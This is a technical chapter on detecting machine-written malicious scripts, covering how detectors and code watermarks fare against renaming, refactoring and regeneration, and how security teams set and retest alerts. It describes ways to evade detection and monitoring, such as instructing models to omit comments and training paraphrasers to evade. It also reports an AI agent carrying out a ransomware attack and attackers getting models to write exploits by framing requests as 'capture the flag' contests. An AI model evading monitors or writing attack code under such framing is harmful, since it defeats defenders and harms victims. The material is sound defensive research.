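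## Testing the signal against renaming and rewriting

A suppression instruction takes effect while the model is writing the code. A person, an ordinary program or another model can rewrite the code afterwards. Rewriting isn't always a sign of concealment, since developers rename variables and run formatting tools every day.

### What a rewrite has to keep

Paraphrased code has to keep working, whereas a paraphrased essay only has to keep roughly the same meaning, and readers will forgive an odd word. Lee, Hong and colleagues note in *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) that a programming language offers few ways to express the same thing, and that a single wrong token can break a program.

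This requirement protects only the text that the computer uses. In the script that lists large files, it protects very little of what a reader would find informative:

| Part of the script | What a rewrite can do with it |
|---|---|
| Docstring and comment | Change or delete them freely |
| `limit_bytes`, `find_large_files` | Replace them, if every use changes too |
| Blank lines and spacing | Change most of it, though Python needs consistent indentation |
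| The function and the loop | Rearrange them, if the result is the same |
| `Path`, `rglob` | Replace them only with another way of searching folders |
| The folder name "reports" and the limit of 50 | Keep the same values, though they can be written differently |

Rewrites differ in how deeply they change the code. Renaming changes only the names the author chose, and reformatting changes only the layout. Restructuring changes how the statements are organized. Regeneration means having another model write the program again.

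### Renaming

In *AICD Bench*, Orel and colleagues found that naming patterns were central to how detectors separate human code from machine code, partly because these patterns carry over across programming languages.

In another experiment, a detector did much worse without any words. Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Droid*, gave a small neural network only the syntax tree of each program. Its F1 score for telling human from machine code was about 60 out of 100. Adding the type of each part didn't help, but adding the text, which includes the names, raised the score to 77.

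Structure was far more useful to Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, who used syntax alone to identify the right author among 62 human programmers 96% of the time. This doesn't conflict with the result in *Droid*, because a person's habits can be distinctive among 62 people without being typical of humans in general. The network in *Droid* was also simple, and a better design might beat it.

Renaming may still do less damage to attribution than to detection, which fits the small losses that Tihanyi and colleagues measured on mangled code.

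### Reformatting

A formatting tool can standardize a file's spacing in a fraction of a second, so someone could easily disrupt a detector that depends on layout without meaning to. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much their detector depends on layout.

They started from a small code model and trained two add-ons for it, one on machine-written files and one on human-written files. Each add-on gives a probability for every token in a file, and the detector compares them:

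s = log p(machine) − log p(human)

If the machine add-on gives a token a probability of 40% and the human add-on gives it 20%, s is log 2, or about 0.69. A file's score is the average of s over its tokens, and a high score suggests that a machine wrote the file. The score uses both add-ons because subtracting their log probabilities cancels out whatever would be predictable in anyone's code.

The test used 2,541 human files and six kinds of file in which a model had written some or all of the code. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which are much newer than those in most detection studies. Xu and colleagues then removed all indentation and blank lines, reduced each remaining gap to a single space, and scored the files again. The table gives the AUC.

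| How a model was involved | Original layout | Layout erased |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrote the file from a description | 0.964 | 0.925 |
| The same, by models not used in training | 0.968 | 0.941 |
| Rewrote a human file completely | 0.972 | 0.914 |
| Refactored parts of a human file | 0.810 | 0.741 |
| Completed a human file | 0.711 | 0.675 |
| Filled gaps in a human file | 0.601 | 0.619 |
| Average | 0.838 | 0.802 |

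Erasing the layout reduced the detector's performance in five of the six cases, but it still worked well on files written entirely by a model. A separate detector given only spacing averaged 0.600. Layout is therefore a minor part of the evidence here, although erasing it would presumably do more harm to a detector built on counts of blank lines, like some of Rahman and colleagues' classifiers.

### Restructuring

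Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. In Xu and colleagues' refactored files, a model had changed about a third of the lines, typically two at a time. The detector's AUC on these files was 0.810. At a threshold that wrongly flagged about 5% of human-written files, it caught only 51% of the refactored files, compared with 89% of the complete rewrites.

Scattered edits are hard to find because the model has to match the surrounding code and because the file's average comes mostly from human lines. But these tests began with human code, so they show how visible a model's changes are in someone else's program. An attacker's script would more likely be written by a model and then edited by others, and these tests don't measure how much of the first model's style would remain.

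Restructuring can also stop investigators from recognising two versions of the same tool. Clone detectors check whether two pieces of code do the same job. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) tested them on pairs of code before and after rewriting that preserved behaviour. On one dataset, GPT-OSS's F1 score fell by an average of 27 points. Some detectors also changed rank, so the best one on the original code wasn't necessarily the best on the rewritten code.

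### Regeneration by another model

Xu and colleagues detected machine authorship slightly better in human files that a model had completely rewritten than in files written from a description. The AUC for the rewritten files was 0.972. The rewriting model had replaced the person's coding habits with its own.

If the original is already machine-written, the new version will probably still look machine-written for the same reason. *CodeMirage*, a 2025 benchmark that included paraphrased code, provides some support for this. According to Orel and colleagues, fine-tuned detectors had F1 scores above 80% on the benchmark.

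A classifier that attributes rewritten code by comparing it with known models may identify the model that did the rewriting. An investigator who takes that model for the original author could then request account records from the wrong company.

A lack of shared text does not show that two programs are unrelated. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) makes this argument about models that rewrite whole projects with access to the original. Shared addresses, file names or unusual errors may still link two tools when their wording no longer does.

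### Droid and code made to look human

A rewrite that happens to remove some evidence is less of a test than code that someone has tried to pass off as human. *Droid* was the first large collection of code to include such samples. It contains 1.06 million samples in seven programming languages, with code from 43 models in 11 families. The samples come from general software, programming contests and research projects, and fall into four classes:

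- Human-written code makes up 47%.
- Machine-generated code makes up 25%.
- Machine-refined code makes up 13%. A model had continued a person's code, filled a gap in it or rewritten it.
- Adversarial code makes up 15%. About half came from models told to write like a person, and the rest from models trained to prefer human-style answers.

Orel and colleagues first tested existing detectors without modification, then trained three further on the collection. They also built their own detector, DroidDetect, in two sizes. The table shows how often each detector flagged human-written code and how often it caught adversarial code, before and after training on *Droid*.

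| Detector | Human code flagged, before | After | Adversarial code caught, before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| M4 | 60% | 9% | 73% | 67% |
| CoDet-M4 | 62% | 4% | 63% | 51% |
| GPTSniffer | 35% | 3% | 49% | 55% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 16% | – | 48% | – |
| GPTZero | 47% | – | 10% | – |
| DroidDetect, small | – | 7% | – | 92% |
| DroidDetect, large | – | 2% | – | 92% |

Before training, CoDet-M4 flagged 63% of adversarial code and 62% of human code, which is no better than guessing. After training, it caught fewer adversarial samples but hardly ever flagged human code. M4 also caught fewer adversarial samples after training, so both detectors would seem to have got worse if judged on those samples alone. GPTZero did worse than guessing, since it was more likely to flag human code than code made to look human.

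DroidDetect caught far more than the others. Orel and colleagues credit its training on adversarial samples and conclude that a modest amount of such data fixes the problem. That may be right, but they give no score for DroidDetect without those samples, so the table doesn't show how much of the result comes from the data and how much from the underlying model. The adversarial test samples were also made with the same methods as the training samples, so DroidDetect could score lower on code made to look human in a new way.

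*Droid* also tests DroidDetect on code from outside its own dataset. The detector recognised about 99% of 15,000 Python programs that Llama 3.3 had rewritten, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that complete rewrites are easy to detect. On human code from another collection, the small version was right 94% of the time and the large version 96%. Their false positive rates were therefore 6% and 4%, higher than the large version's 2% on *Droid*'s own data.

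DroidDetect scored lower on mixed code when more of the human-written part remained, with a moderate correlation of −0.43. When it misclassified adversarial samples, it usually labeled them as human-written.

In *AICD Bench* (2026), which builds on *Droid*, Orel and colleagues drew half of the test samples for the four-class task from sources that weren't in the training data. The table shows how often the best detector recognised each class and which wrong labels made up most of its mistakes.

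| True class | Labelled correctly | Most common mistake |
|---|---:|---|
| Human | 76.7% | Hybrid (14.6%) |
| Machine | 78.1% | Hybrid (13.2%) |
| Hybrid | 39.1% | Machine (58.1%) |
| Adversarial | 72.2% | Machine (18.6%) |

The detector classified only 7.3% of the adversarial samples, which were made to look human-written, as human, about the same as in *Droid*. But it also put 23.3% of the human samples in one of the other classes. Its macro-F1 was 61.65 out of 100.

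Most hybrid samples were classified as machine-written. This error matters a great deal if a team has to decide how much of the work a contributor did, but less if it only wants to know whether a model was involved.

### What studies of prose add

Researchers have tested detectors of ordinary prose against rewriting for longer than they have tested detectors of code. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) trace this testing to Krishna and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that paraphrasing could make detectors fail. The RAID benchmark of 2024 helped make paraphrasing a standard test.

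Shill and Nandi ran nine detectors on texts from RAID. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts and left it there, as a user would have to. One altered version of the texts was paraphrased by Krishna and colleagues' model, and another had about a fifth of its words replaced with synonyms. The table shows how much machine-written text six of the detectors caught.

| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Synonyms |
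|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Lastde | 41% | 18% | 9% |
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 6% | 9% |
| RADAR | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| RoBERTa | 23% | 19% | 17% |

Paraphrasing lowered the share of machine-written texts that Binoculars caught by only six percentage points, while the detector's AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.935. Both can happen because the AUC averages over every threshold, while a detector in use has just one. The paraphraser had made the machine-written texts more alike, which improved the overall ranking but left fewer of them above the threshold in use. A vendor who reported only the AUC could present this loss as an improvement.

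Paraphrasing can still defeat detectors when the paraphraser is trained to evade them. Shill and Nandi cite a 2026 study in which such a paraphraser cut the average detection rate to 0.1%. They found that which model wrote the text usually mattered more than any alteration they tried.

Shill and Nandi mainly criticize earlier work for altering only the machine-written texts, since people also run their writing through grammar checkers and paraphrasers. When they altered the human texts too, none of the apparent gains in AUC remained significant. In the worst case, invisible characters in human text made one detector flag 98% of it. Removing the characters before scoring solved this completely, but no such cleaning could undo the synonym substitutions.

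Definitions also differ on how much editing by a model makes a text machine-written. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports near-zero false positive rates when frontier models are used to detect machine-written prose. Its benchmarks count any human text that has passed through a model as machine-written, though the lightest edits changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, counts a text as machine-written only if the editing passes a threshold. Flagging the same document can therefore be correct under one definition and a false positive under the other. Xu and colleagues take the stricter view for code and count a file as machine-written if a model wrote any part of it.

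Some of the original model's habits also seem to survive rewriting. Shill and Nandi say their results support a finding by McGovern and colleagues (2025) that a model's fingerprint in prose remains after paraphrasing. They also cite a study that found that imitating a different style can make machine text easier to detect, because the rewriting leaves its own signature.

Not all of this carries over to code. The rewriter's signature does, judging by how easily Xu and colleagues and DroidDetect recognised complete rewrites. The effect of synonyms probably carries over in part, since renaming also replaces likely words with less likely ones, which should affect detectors based on predictability most. Tihanyi and colleagues showed that a model's fingerprint in code survives shortened names, but shortening names is a much shallower change than paraphrasing. The need to test both sides applies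 to code at least as strongly, because so many human projects use automatic formatting.

### Watermarks

All the detectors described so far look for habits that a model has by accident. A watermark is a pattern that the model's provider adds deliberately so that a test can find it later.

A common method works on word choice. At each step, the system divides all possible tokens at random into a green list and a red list, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing. Someone who can recreate the lists counts the green tokens and calculates how far the count exceeds chance:

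z = (G − γN) ÷ √(Nγ(1 − γ))

N is the number of tokens tested, G is the number that are green, and γ is the share of all tokens on the green list. Suppose γ is 0.25 and 40 of 100 tokens are green. Chance would give about 25, so z is 15 ÷ 4.33, or about 3.5, which is strong evidence. If 8 of 20 tokens are green, the share is the same but z is only about 1.5.

Code is hard to watermark because programs are often short and, at many points, only one token will work. Pushing the model towards a green token at those points can break the program. Lee and colleagues' method, SWEET, applies the watermark only where the entropy is high, meaning that the model had a real choice. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, SWEET had an AUC of 0.943 and lowered the share of problems solved from 33.4% to 32.6%.

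But where a model has a choice, it is often over a name. If 40 of the 100 tokens in the example belong to variable names and someone replaces them all, about a quarter of the new ones will be green by chance. The expected number of green tokens falls from 40 to 34, and z from 3.5 to 2.1. A new name can also change the lists for the tokens after it, which weakens the watermark further. When Lee and colleagues renamed every variable in 273 watermarked programs, the AUC fell to about 0.8.

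Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWaRL*, avoid word lists. They train the model itself to write in a recognisable way:

1. The model writes several answers to a programming task.
2. Each answer earns a reward for passing tests and another if a detector recognises it as the model's work.
3. Training makes the kinds of answer with high rewards more likely.
4. From time to time, the detector trains on the model's latest output, so that the two stay in step.

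SWaRL's watermark is a pattern spread through the code. When Javidnia and colleagues replaced up to half of the identifiers with names from human code, SWaRL's AUC stayed high while SWEET's declined. They also had two other models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, refactor the programs.

| Problems and watermark | AUC before | After Qwen | After DeepSeek |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HumanEval, SWEET | 0.798 | 0.704 | 0.707 |
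| HumanEval, SWaRL | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.684 |
| MBPP, SWEET | 0.898 | 0.787 | 0.747 |
| MBPP, SWaRL | 0.904 | 0.819 | 0.884 |

Javidnia and colleagues emphasise that SWaRL loses the smallest share of its AUC among the methods with a usable watermark. On HumanEval, however, its AUC started lower, and SWEET's was still slightly higher after both rewrites. SWaRL's advantage is clearer on MBPP and in code quality. It solved 58% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 42% for SWEET and 55% for the same model without a watermark.

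These results are not yet good enough for a working alert. An AUC of 0.7 means that, given one AI-written and one human-written program, the detector ranks them wrongly three times in ten, and the tables don't give a detection rate at a low false positive rate. Both teams also altered only the generated programs, the one-sided design that Shill and Nandi criticise. Javidnia and colleagues leave whole projects and compiled programs to future work, so these results would not help with a tool like ENCFORGE.

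The larger limitation is that watermarking requires cooperation from the provider, which has to build in the watermark and, in SWaRL's design, also keeps the detector. An investigator would have to ask each likely provider to test the script, and none would find a watermark if the operator had used a model without one. Lee and colleagues also warn that if a watermark's secret leaks, someone could add the watermark to other text. Investigators would then have one more kind of planted identity to rule out.

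### Purpose can disappear before authorship

Rewriting code can destroy evidence of who wrote it, what it was for, or both. The tests above scored only authorship and didn't count how many statements of purpose were left, so a good score after rewriting doesn't show whether a reader could still learn why the code existed.

Xu and colleagues made the closest measurement by recalculating their detector's scores using only some of the tokens. The last column shows the share of machine-involved files the detector caught when it flagged 1% of human-written files.

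| Tokens in the score | AUC | Files caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 0.837 | 47.1% |
| All except comments | 0.802 | 21.4% |
| Comments only | 0.787 | 22.9% |

Without the comments, the detector could still rank files almost as well, so the remaining code contains evidence of authorship. But a team that could tolerate few false alarms would lose more than half of its detections, and it shouldn't assume it can still identify authorship reliably once the comments are gone.

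Whether evidence of purpose survives rewriting depends on where it appears. Someone rewriting JADEPUFFER's payloads could delete the comment "High-ROI databases to drop", which would remove the stated reason for choosing those databases. They could also reword the ransom note, but they would have to keep the demand, the database names and the payment address.

When a second model regenerates the code, it may write its own comments. If it saw only bare code, it guessed the purpose from the same code the investigator has, so its comments add no independent evidence. If it saw the original comments, it may have repeated them, softened them or dropped the one that mattered. An investigator who finds both versions should quote the earlier one.

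A report on a rewritten script therefore needs separate findings on authorship and purpose. An analyst may conclude that a script was probably machine-written without knowing its purpose. Rewriting can also remove every sign of the author but leave a demand for money that shows what the script is for.

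## Setting alerts and keeping them calibrated

Every alert takes someone's time, so a security team needs to know how many of its alerts will matter. Most teams want to find malicious scripts, but an authorship detector flags machine-written ones.

### 100,000 scripts

Suppose a company examines 100,000 scripts, of which 100 are malicious. AI wrote 80% of the malicious scripts and 60% of the benign ones. The company's detector flags 90% of AI-written scripts and 5% of human-written ones. These rates are better than most detectors achieve on unfamiliar code.

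| | Scripts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious, machine-written | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Malicious, human-written | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Benign, machine-written | 59,940 | 53,946 | 5,994 |
| Benign, human-written | 39,960 | 1,998 | 37,962 |
| Total | 100,000 | 56,017 | 43,983 |

The detector flags 73 malicious scripts and about 55,900 benign ones, so 0.13% of its alerts are correct, compared with 0.1% if scripts were chosen at random. At a minute per alert, one person would need more than 900 hours to read them all.

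A better detector wouldn't help, because machines write most of the benign scripts too. Even a perfect authorship detector would flag 80 malicious scripts and 59,940 benign ones, so only 0.13% of its alerts would be for malicious scripts.

Machine authorship was a better clue when few people used AI for ordinary work. If machines had written only 1% of the benign scripts, about 1.2% of the same detector's alerts would have been correct. That rate is roughly nine times higher, but still too low for a team to act on.

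### How much ordinary code machines write

Some companies are already well past the 60% in the example. Anthropic reported in its stock market prospectus, filed in October 2026, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

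If machines wrote 90% of the benign scripts in the example and still wrote 80% of the malicious ones, the detector would flag about 81,400 benign scripts. Only 0.09% of all flagged scripts would be malicious, slightly less than the share among all scripts.

AI companies aren't typical, so a team should measure its own share of AI-written code. Khosravani and Mockus studied public projects with at least one commit traceable to an AI agent. Such commits grew from 1.6% of these projects' activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, excluding ordinary bots. The true share is probably higher, since many agents don't sign their work. With growth this fast, a measurement from last year is of little use.

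The share of malicious scripts written with AI is harder to find. In The CyberWire's podcast *Only Malware in the Building 3.10.26* (2026), Selena Larson said that she and her colleagues had seen "every script under the sun" written with AI, which suggests a high share but isn't a count.

### A rule for stated purposes

The company could instead search comments and printed messages for a stated harmful purpose. Suppose such a rule matches 30% of the malicious scripts and 0.01% of the benign ones. It would raise 40 alerts, 30 of them correct, for a precision of 75%. One person could read all 40 in a morning.

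A rule that matches only one benign script in 10,000 needs careful wording. The word "drop" appears in a lot of database maintenance code, and "ransom" appears in tools that protect against ransomware. The rule should look for a goal or a choice of target, two of the labels from the reading procedure, and skip descriptions of steps. JADEPUFFER's "High-ROI databases to drop" would then match, but "Create new admin user" would not. If the rule matched one benign script in 1,000 instead, it would raise about 100 false alerts and its precision would fall to 23%.

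Suppression has the same effect on precision. If operators told their models not to comment and the rule then matched only 3% of malicious scripts, it would raise 13 alerts, three of them correct, so precision would again be 23%. The number of false alerts would stay at ten, so a team that tracked only false alerts wouldn't notice that the rule was missing nine tenths of the malicious scripts it used to catch.

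Growth in ordinary code also lowers precision. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November put the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. If the number of benign scripts in the example grew 45-fold and the number of malicious ones stayed the same, the rule would raise about 450 false alerts for its 30 correct ones, a precision of 6%.

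People can't be expected to compensate by reading more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human review commentary per line fell.

A narrower rule, such as one that flags a software flaw's catalogue number in a password, may hold up better against this growth. *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* (Morin, 2026) describes attackers who got models to write working exploits by presenting the request as a "capture the flag" contest, a common hacking exercise. The flaw's catalogue number, which the attacker had typed into the request, then turned up in command headers, passwords and access logs. Such numbers are common in the comments of security software, but an ordinary user has little reason to put one in a password.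 Morin expects attackers to start faking such traces, and her report of what Sysdig saw gives no false positive rate.

### Why public samples make poor test data

The 30% and 0.01% in the example are invented, and a real team has to measure them. Public collections such as VirusTotal are the obvious source of malicious scripts, but most of their contents have never been used in an attack.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 samples with some link to AI, from ransomware that calls an LLM to cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the file name. The researchers searched for these files in records from endpoints (computers and servers) that run Palo Alto Networks' protection software and found 12, or 3%. They found 15 to 20 in records of files that the company's firewalls and endpoint software had sent for analysis.

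The other samples were of three kinds:

- Demonstrations of a technique, the largest group. They often targeted only the machine they ran on or private network addresses, and many had a single upload, from a research organisation. Some demanded ransom to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover the money.
- Copies of known AI malware that companies had submitted to test their own defences, often several times within a short period.
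- Conventional malware that used an AI brand as bait.

A rule could therefore match 30% of the 405 samples without matching any of the 12 that reached real machines. Demonstrations are particularly likely to inflate the match rate, because their authors want readers to understand them. Arctic Wolf's 22,331 files also came from malware collections, so the same caution applies to them.

The 12 samples aren't a good test set either. Seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several research teams believe was partly written with an LLM. Another was included only because it arrived alongside AI-branded bait. The FunkSec samples were compiled, so their comments were gone. The readable evidence Unit 42 reports consists of project names such as `Darkfunk.pdb`. Unit 42 also takes seven builds in six days as a sign of LLM assistance, but a programmer without an LLM can easily rebuild a program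 that often.

More than 3% of AI-written malware may be dangerous. The endpoint records end in June 2025, a year before the JADEPUFFER attack. The search also relied on file hashes, which change if a single character in the file changes. Hash matching can find a program that an attacker sends to many victims, but an agent that writes new commands for each victim rarely produces the same file twice. Even if JADEPUFFER's 600 payloads were in a public collection, they might match nothing on the next victim's machines.

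Verbose debug messages are an unreliable sign that a script is a demonstration. Unit 42 describes them as something "no operational threat actor would leave enabled", but JADEPUFFER's agent printed messages throughout a real attack. Filtering out scripts that print them would discard cases that a purpose rule should catch. Private network addresses are unreliable too, since attackers use them once they are inside a network. Upload history is a safer sign, and scripts from the team's own past incidents are better still. A team without enough incidents can still use public samples to check that a rule works at all, but shouldn't quote the result as a catch rate.

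### Looking for traces or relying on behaviour

Analysts disagree about how much attention the text in code deserves. Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security, a company that fights advertising fraud, finds it useful. Interviewed in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Kaye says that comments describing every function in the same format, sometimes with emoji, are signs that a model wrote a malicious script. In compiled programs, Kaye looks for log messages with uniform structure and good spelling.

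Kaye's reason, that malware writers don't document their functions, is too strong, because comments made up 13% of lines in the median malware project that Vouvoutsis and colleagues examined. The uniform format may be a better sign than the comments themselves. Kaye also accepts that not all code with these features comes from a model. The features are signs of authorship, which is a poor guide to malice, as the example showed. They are more useful for linking apps that belong to the same fraud campaign, and Kaye's team now sees campaigns with hundreds of apps, up from tens.

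Morin argues for the signal more strongly, but she describes self-narration as "behavioral patterns to hunt for", not as signatures to block. Blocking is automatic, so each false match stops legitimate work. In a hunt, an analyst searches the records and judges each result, so a false match takes only a few minutes to dismiss.

Unit 42 would rely on behaviour. All 12 samples on endpoints triggered alerts from existing methods, such as watching what a file does in an isolated environment and noticing an unusual digital signature. Unit 42 argues that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". Andy Piazza, who directs threat intelligence there, has said that AI-assisted attacks don't yet require organisations to redesign their defences. In *AI malware*, Scholes (2026) reports that researchers at Expel similarly consider AI-generated malware detectable and subject to the same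 technical limits as any other malware.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 12 samples were already known malware when Unit 42 went looking for them. Malware that no one had recognised would be missing from both the samples and the alerts. The attacks are also changing. In November 2026, Unit 42 reported that attackers were using autonomous AI against semiconductor, defence and civil society organisations.

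But the argument for alerting on behaviour doesn't depend on that score. An attacker who leaves out every comment still has to open the password file, copy the database or encrypt the disk. Text helps with the narrower tasks of deciding what to look at first and guessing what comes next, as with the list of databases that JADEPUFFER's agent planned to delete. A team that has neither kind of alert should build the behavioural ones first. If it already records payloads, searching their text takes little extra work.

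(Both sides have something to sell. Palo Alto Networks makes the products that caught the 12 samples, and Sysdig makes software that records what programs do as they run.)

### From alert to response

A stated harmful purpose should raise a script's priority, but a script without one should not be treated as safe, and the response should depend on what the script does. In the example, 70 of the 99,960 scripts that the purpose rule doesn't match are malicious. That is 0.07%, compared with 0.1% of all scripts. Under suppression, the rate is 0.097%, so a script without a stated purpose is almost as likely to be malicious as the average script.

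| Text | Behaviour | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful purpose | Harmful action | Isolate the machine, save the payload and check any other targets that the text names |
| Harmful purpose | Nothing harmful yet | A person reviews it ahead of other alerts |
| No stated purpose | Harmful action | Isolate the machine and save the payload |
| Claim to be authorised or a test | Harmful action | The same, unless the person responsible for the test confirms it |
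| No stated purpose | Nothing unusual | Keep monitoring as usual |

If a comment could exempt a script from an alert, every attacker would add one.

Alerts also have to be fast. Sysdig found that the average attack on cloud systems takes ten minutes or less, so its benchmark allows five seconds to detect an attack, five minutes to investigate and five minutes to respond. Nobody can read hundreds of payloads in that time, so a program has to search the text first. The response to a harmful action shouldn't wait for someone to interpret the comments.

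### Counting each fact once

An analyst often has several pieces of evidence about one script, such as a comment, a fast repair and a deleted database. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine them:

odds after = odds before × (share of malicious scripts with the evidence ÷ share of benign scripts with it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In the example, the odds before any evidence are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999.

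| Evidence | Malicious scripts | Benign scripts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag from the authorship detector | 73% | 56% | 1.3 |
| Stated harmful purpose | 30% | 0.01% | 3,000 |
| The same, under suppression | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| No stated purpose | 70% | 99.99% | 0.7 |

A stated purpose turns odds of 1 to 999 into about 3 to 1, which is the 75% from before.

Multiplying the ratios for everything in the file is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent among malicious scripts and among benign ones. Signs of machine authorship aren't independent, because tidy comments, separators between commands, capped output and the lack of pauses all suggest the same thing, that an agent was at work. An analyst who gave each of five such signs a ratio of 1.3 would multiply the odds of malice by 3.7. But even certainty that a machine wrote the script should multiply them by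 only 1.33, which is 80% divided by 60%, so any number of these signs together should not raise the odds by more than that.

Rules about text and rules about actions can also overlap. Suppose the company adds a rule for scripts that delete a database along with its backups, and it matches 40% of malicious scripts and 0.1% of benign ones, a ratio of 400. For a script that matches both this rule and the purpose rule, multiplying the purpose rule's odds of 3 to 1 by 400 gives about 1,200 to 1, or near certainty. But suppose five of the ten benign scripts with a stated harmful purpose are the company's own security tests, which imitate an attack in both words and actions. If 20 of the 30 malicious scripts with a stated purpose also delete a database and its backups, then 25 scripts match both rules and 20 of them, or 80%, are malicious. That is only slightly better than the 75% for the purpose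 rule alone. Checking the schedule of security tests would help more here than adding another rule.

A simple way to avoid most double counting is to sort the evidence under three questions before weighing it:

- Who or what was acting? Timing, the shape of the commands and the style of the comments all belong here.
- What was the purpose? Stated goals and choices of target belong here.
- What happened? Only recorded actions belong here. A comment such as "deleting the backups" adds nothing if the log already shows the deletion.

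The analyst then uses the strongest item under each question and treats the others as support. When two rules often match the same scripts, the team should measure how often they are right when both match, as in the security tests example, instead of multiplying the rules' separate figures.

Timing is still useful when the text is gone, but speed alone shows only automation, since an ordinary scheduled script is fast too. A quick repair like JADEPUFFER's is better evidence of an agent.

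### Retesting

A rule can stop working even if no one at the company changes it. Khosravani and Mockus searched commit messages for "Generated by Replit", a phrase the coding tool Replit adds. The search matched 385,668 commits in data up to December 2024 but only four in data up to October 2025. After they rewrote the rule, it matched 312,705, so people had not stopped using Replit.

A team should therefore retest its rules after every major release of a model or coding tool that its staff or its attackers are likely to use, and about once a month in any case, since vendors can change defaults without notice. A workable routine is:

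1. Give the new model or tool a fixed set of harmless tasks, once with default settings and once with an instruction to leave out comments. Compare the comments, names and printed messages with those from the last round.
2. Send payloads from past incidents through the logging system as text, without running them. Check that the text arrives whole and that the rules still match.
3. Run the rules over recent benign scripts and count the matches.
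4. Have a person label a sample of the alerts and a sample of scripts that raised none.
5. If a rule or threshold needs to change, test the new version on scripts that played no part in the change.
6. Record the date and the versions of the rule, the model and the tool.

Step 3 takes more scripts than people expect. Confirming a false positive rate of 0.01% or less with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 benign scripts without a match, because a rule that matches none of n benign scripts could still have a rate as high as about 3 ÷ n. With only 10,000 scripts, the rate could be as high as 0.03%, which would lower the purpose rule's precision from 75% to 50%.

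Step 4 needs fewer labelled items. Khosravani and Mockus aimed to label 30 items for each detection rule they thought likely to drift and eight for most others. If a rule is right on all 30, its true precision is probably at least 89%, but if it is right on all eight, its true precision could be as low as 68%.

The routine should also include a surprise test. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal called oversight red-teaming, in which an organisation directs an AI system to subvert its work and checks whether the usual monitoring catches it. On a smaller scale, the organisation could plant a harmless script with a harmful-sounding comment and see whether an alert reaches a person and how quickly.

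These are the figures to track from one round to the next:

| Figure | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scripts captured with readable text | Falls | A logging fault, or more compiled or encoded code |
| Matches per 10,000 scripts, for each rule | Falls suddenly across unrelated sources | A changed default, or a broken rule |
| Precision of labelled alerts | Falls while false alerts stay level | Fewer malicious scripts that state a purpose |
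| False alerts per week | Rises while the rate per script stays level | More ordinary code |
| Share of confirmed incidents that the rule matched | Falls | Suppression, or attackers using other models |
| Share of benign scripts that the authorship detector flags | Rises | More AI use by staff, or a detector that no longer fits human code |

If the team finds its incidents mainly through the purpose rule, the share of confirmed incidents that the rule matches will be misleadingly close to 100%. Only incidents found another way, such as through a behavioural alert or a customer's complaint, show what the rule misses. Khosravani and Mockus could measure this kind of gap because they used several methods. Searching for Claude Code's own account identified only 3.3% of the Claude Code commits that their methods found in total.

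A rule with few matches can also seem to have decayed when it hasn't. If a rule normally makes three correct matches a month, a month with none will happen by chance about one time in 20. Two empty months in a row would happen by chance about one time in 400, so the team should then look for a cause. It can start by checking whether the rule still matches the saved payloads. If it doesn't, the fault is in the logging or the rule. If it does, but the current models have stopped commenting on the harmless tasks, a default has probably changed. If neither check finds a change, the team can look at the behavioural alerts. If those have dropped too, there may have been fewer attacks. If they continue at the usual rate while the text alerts have stopped, attackers are probably suppressing the comments or using a model that writes fewer of them.
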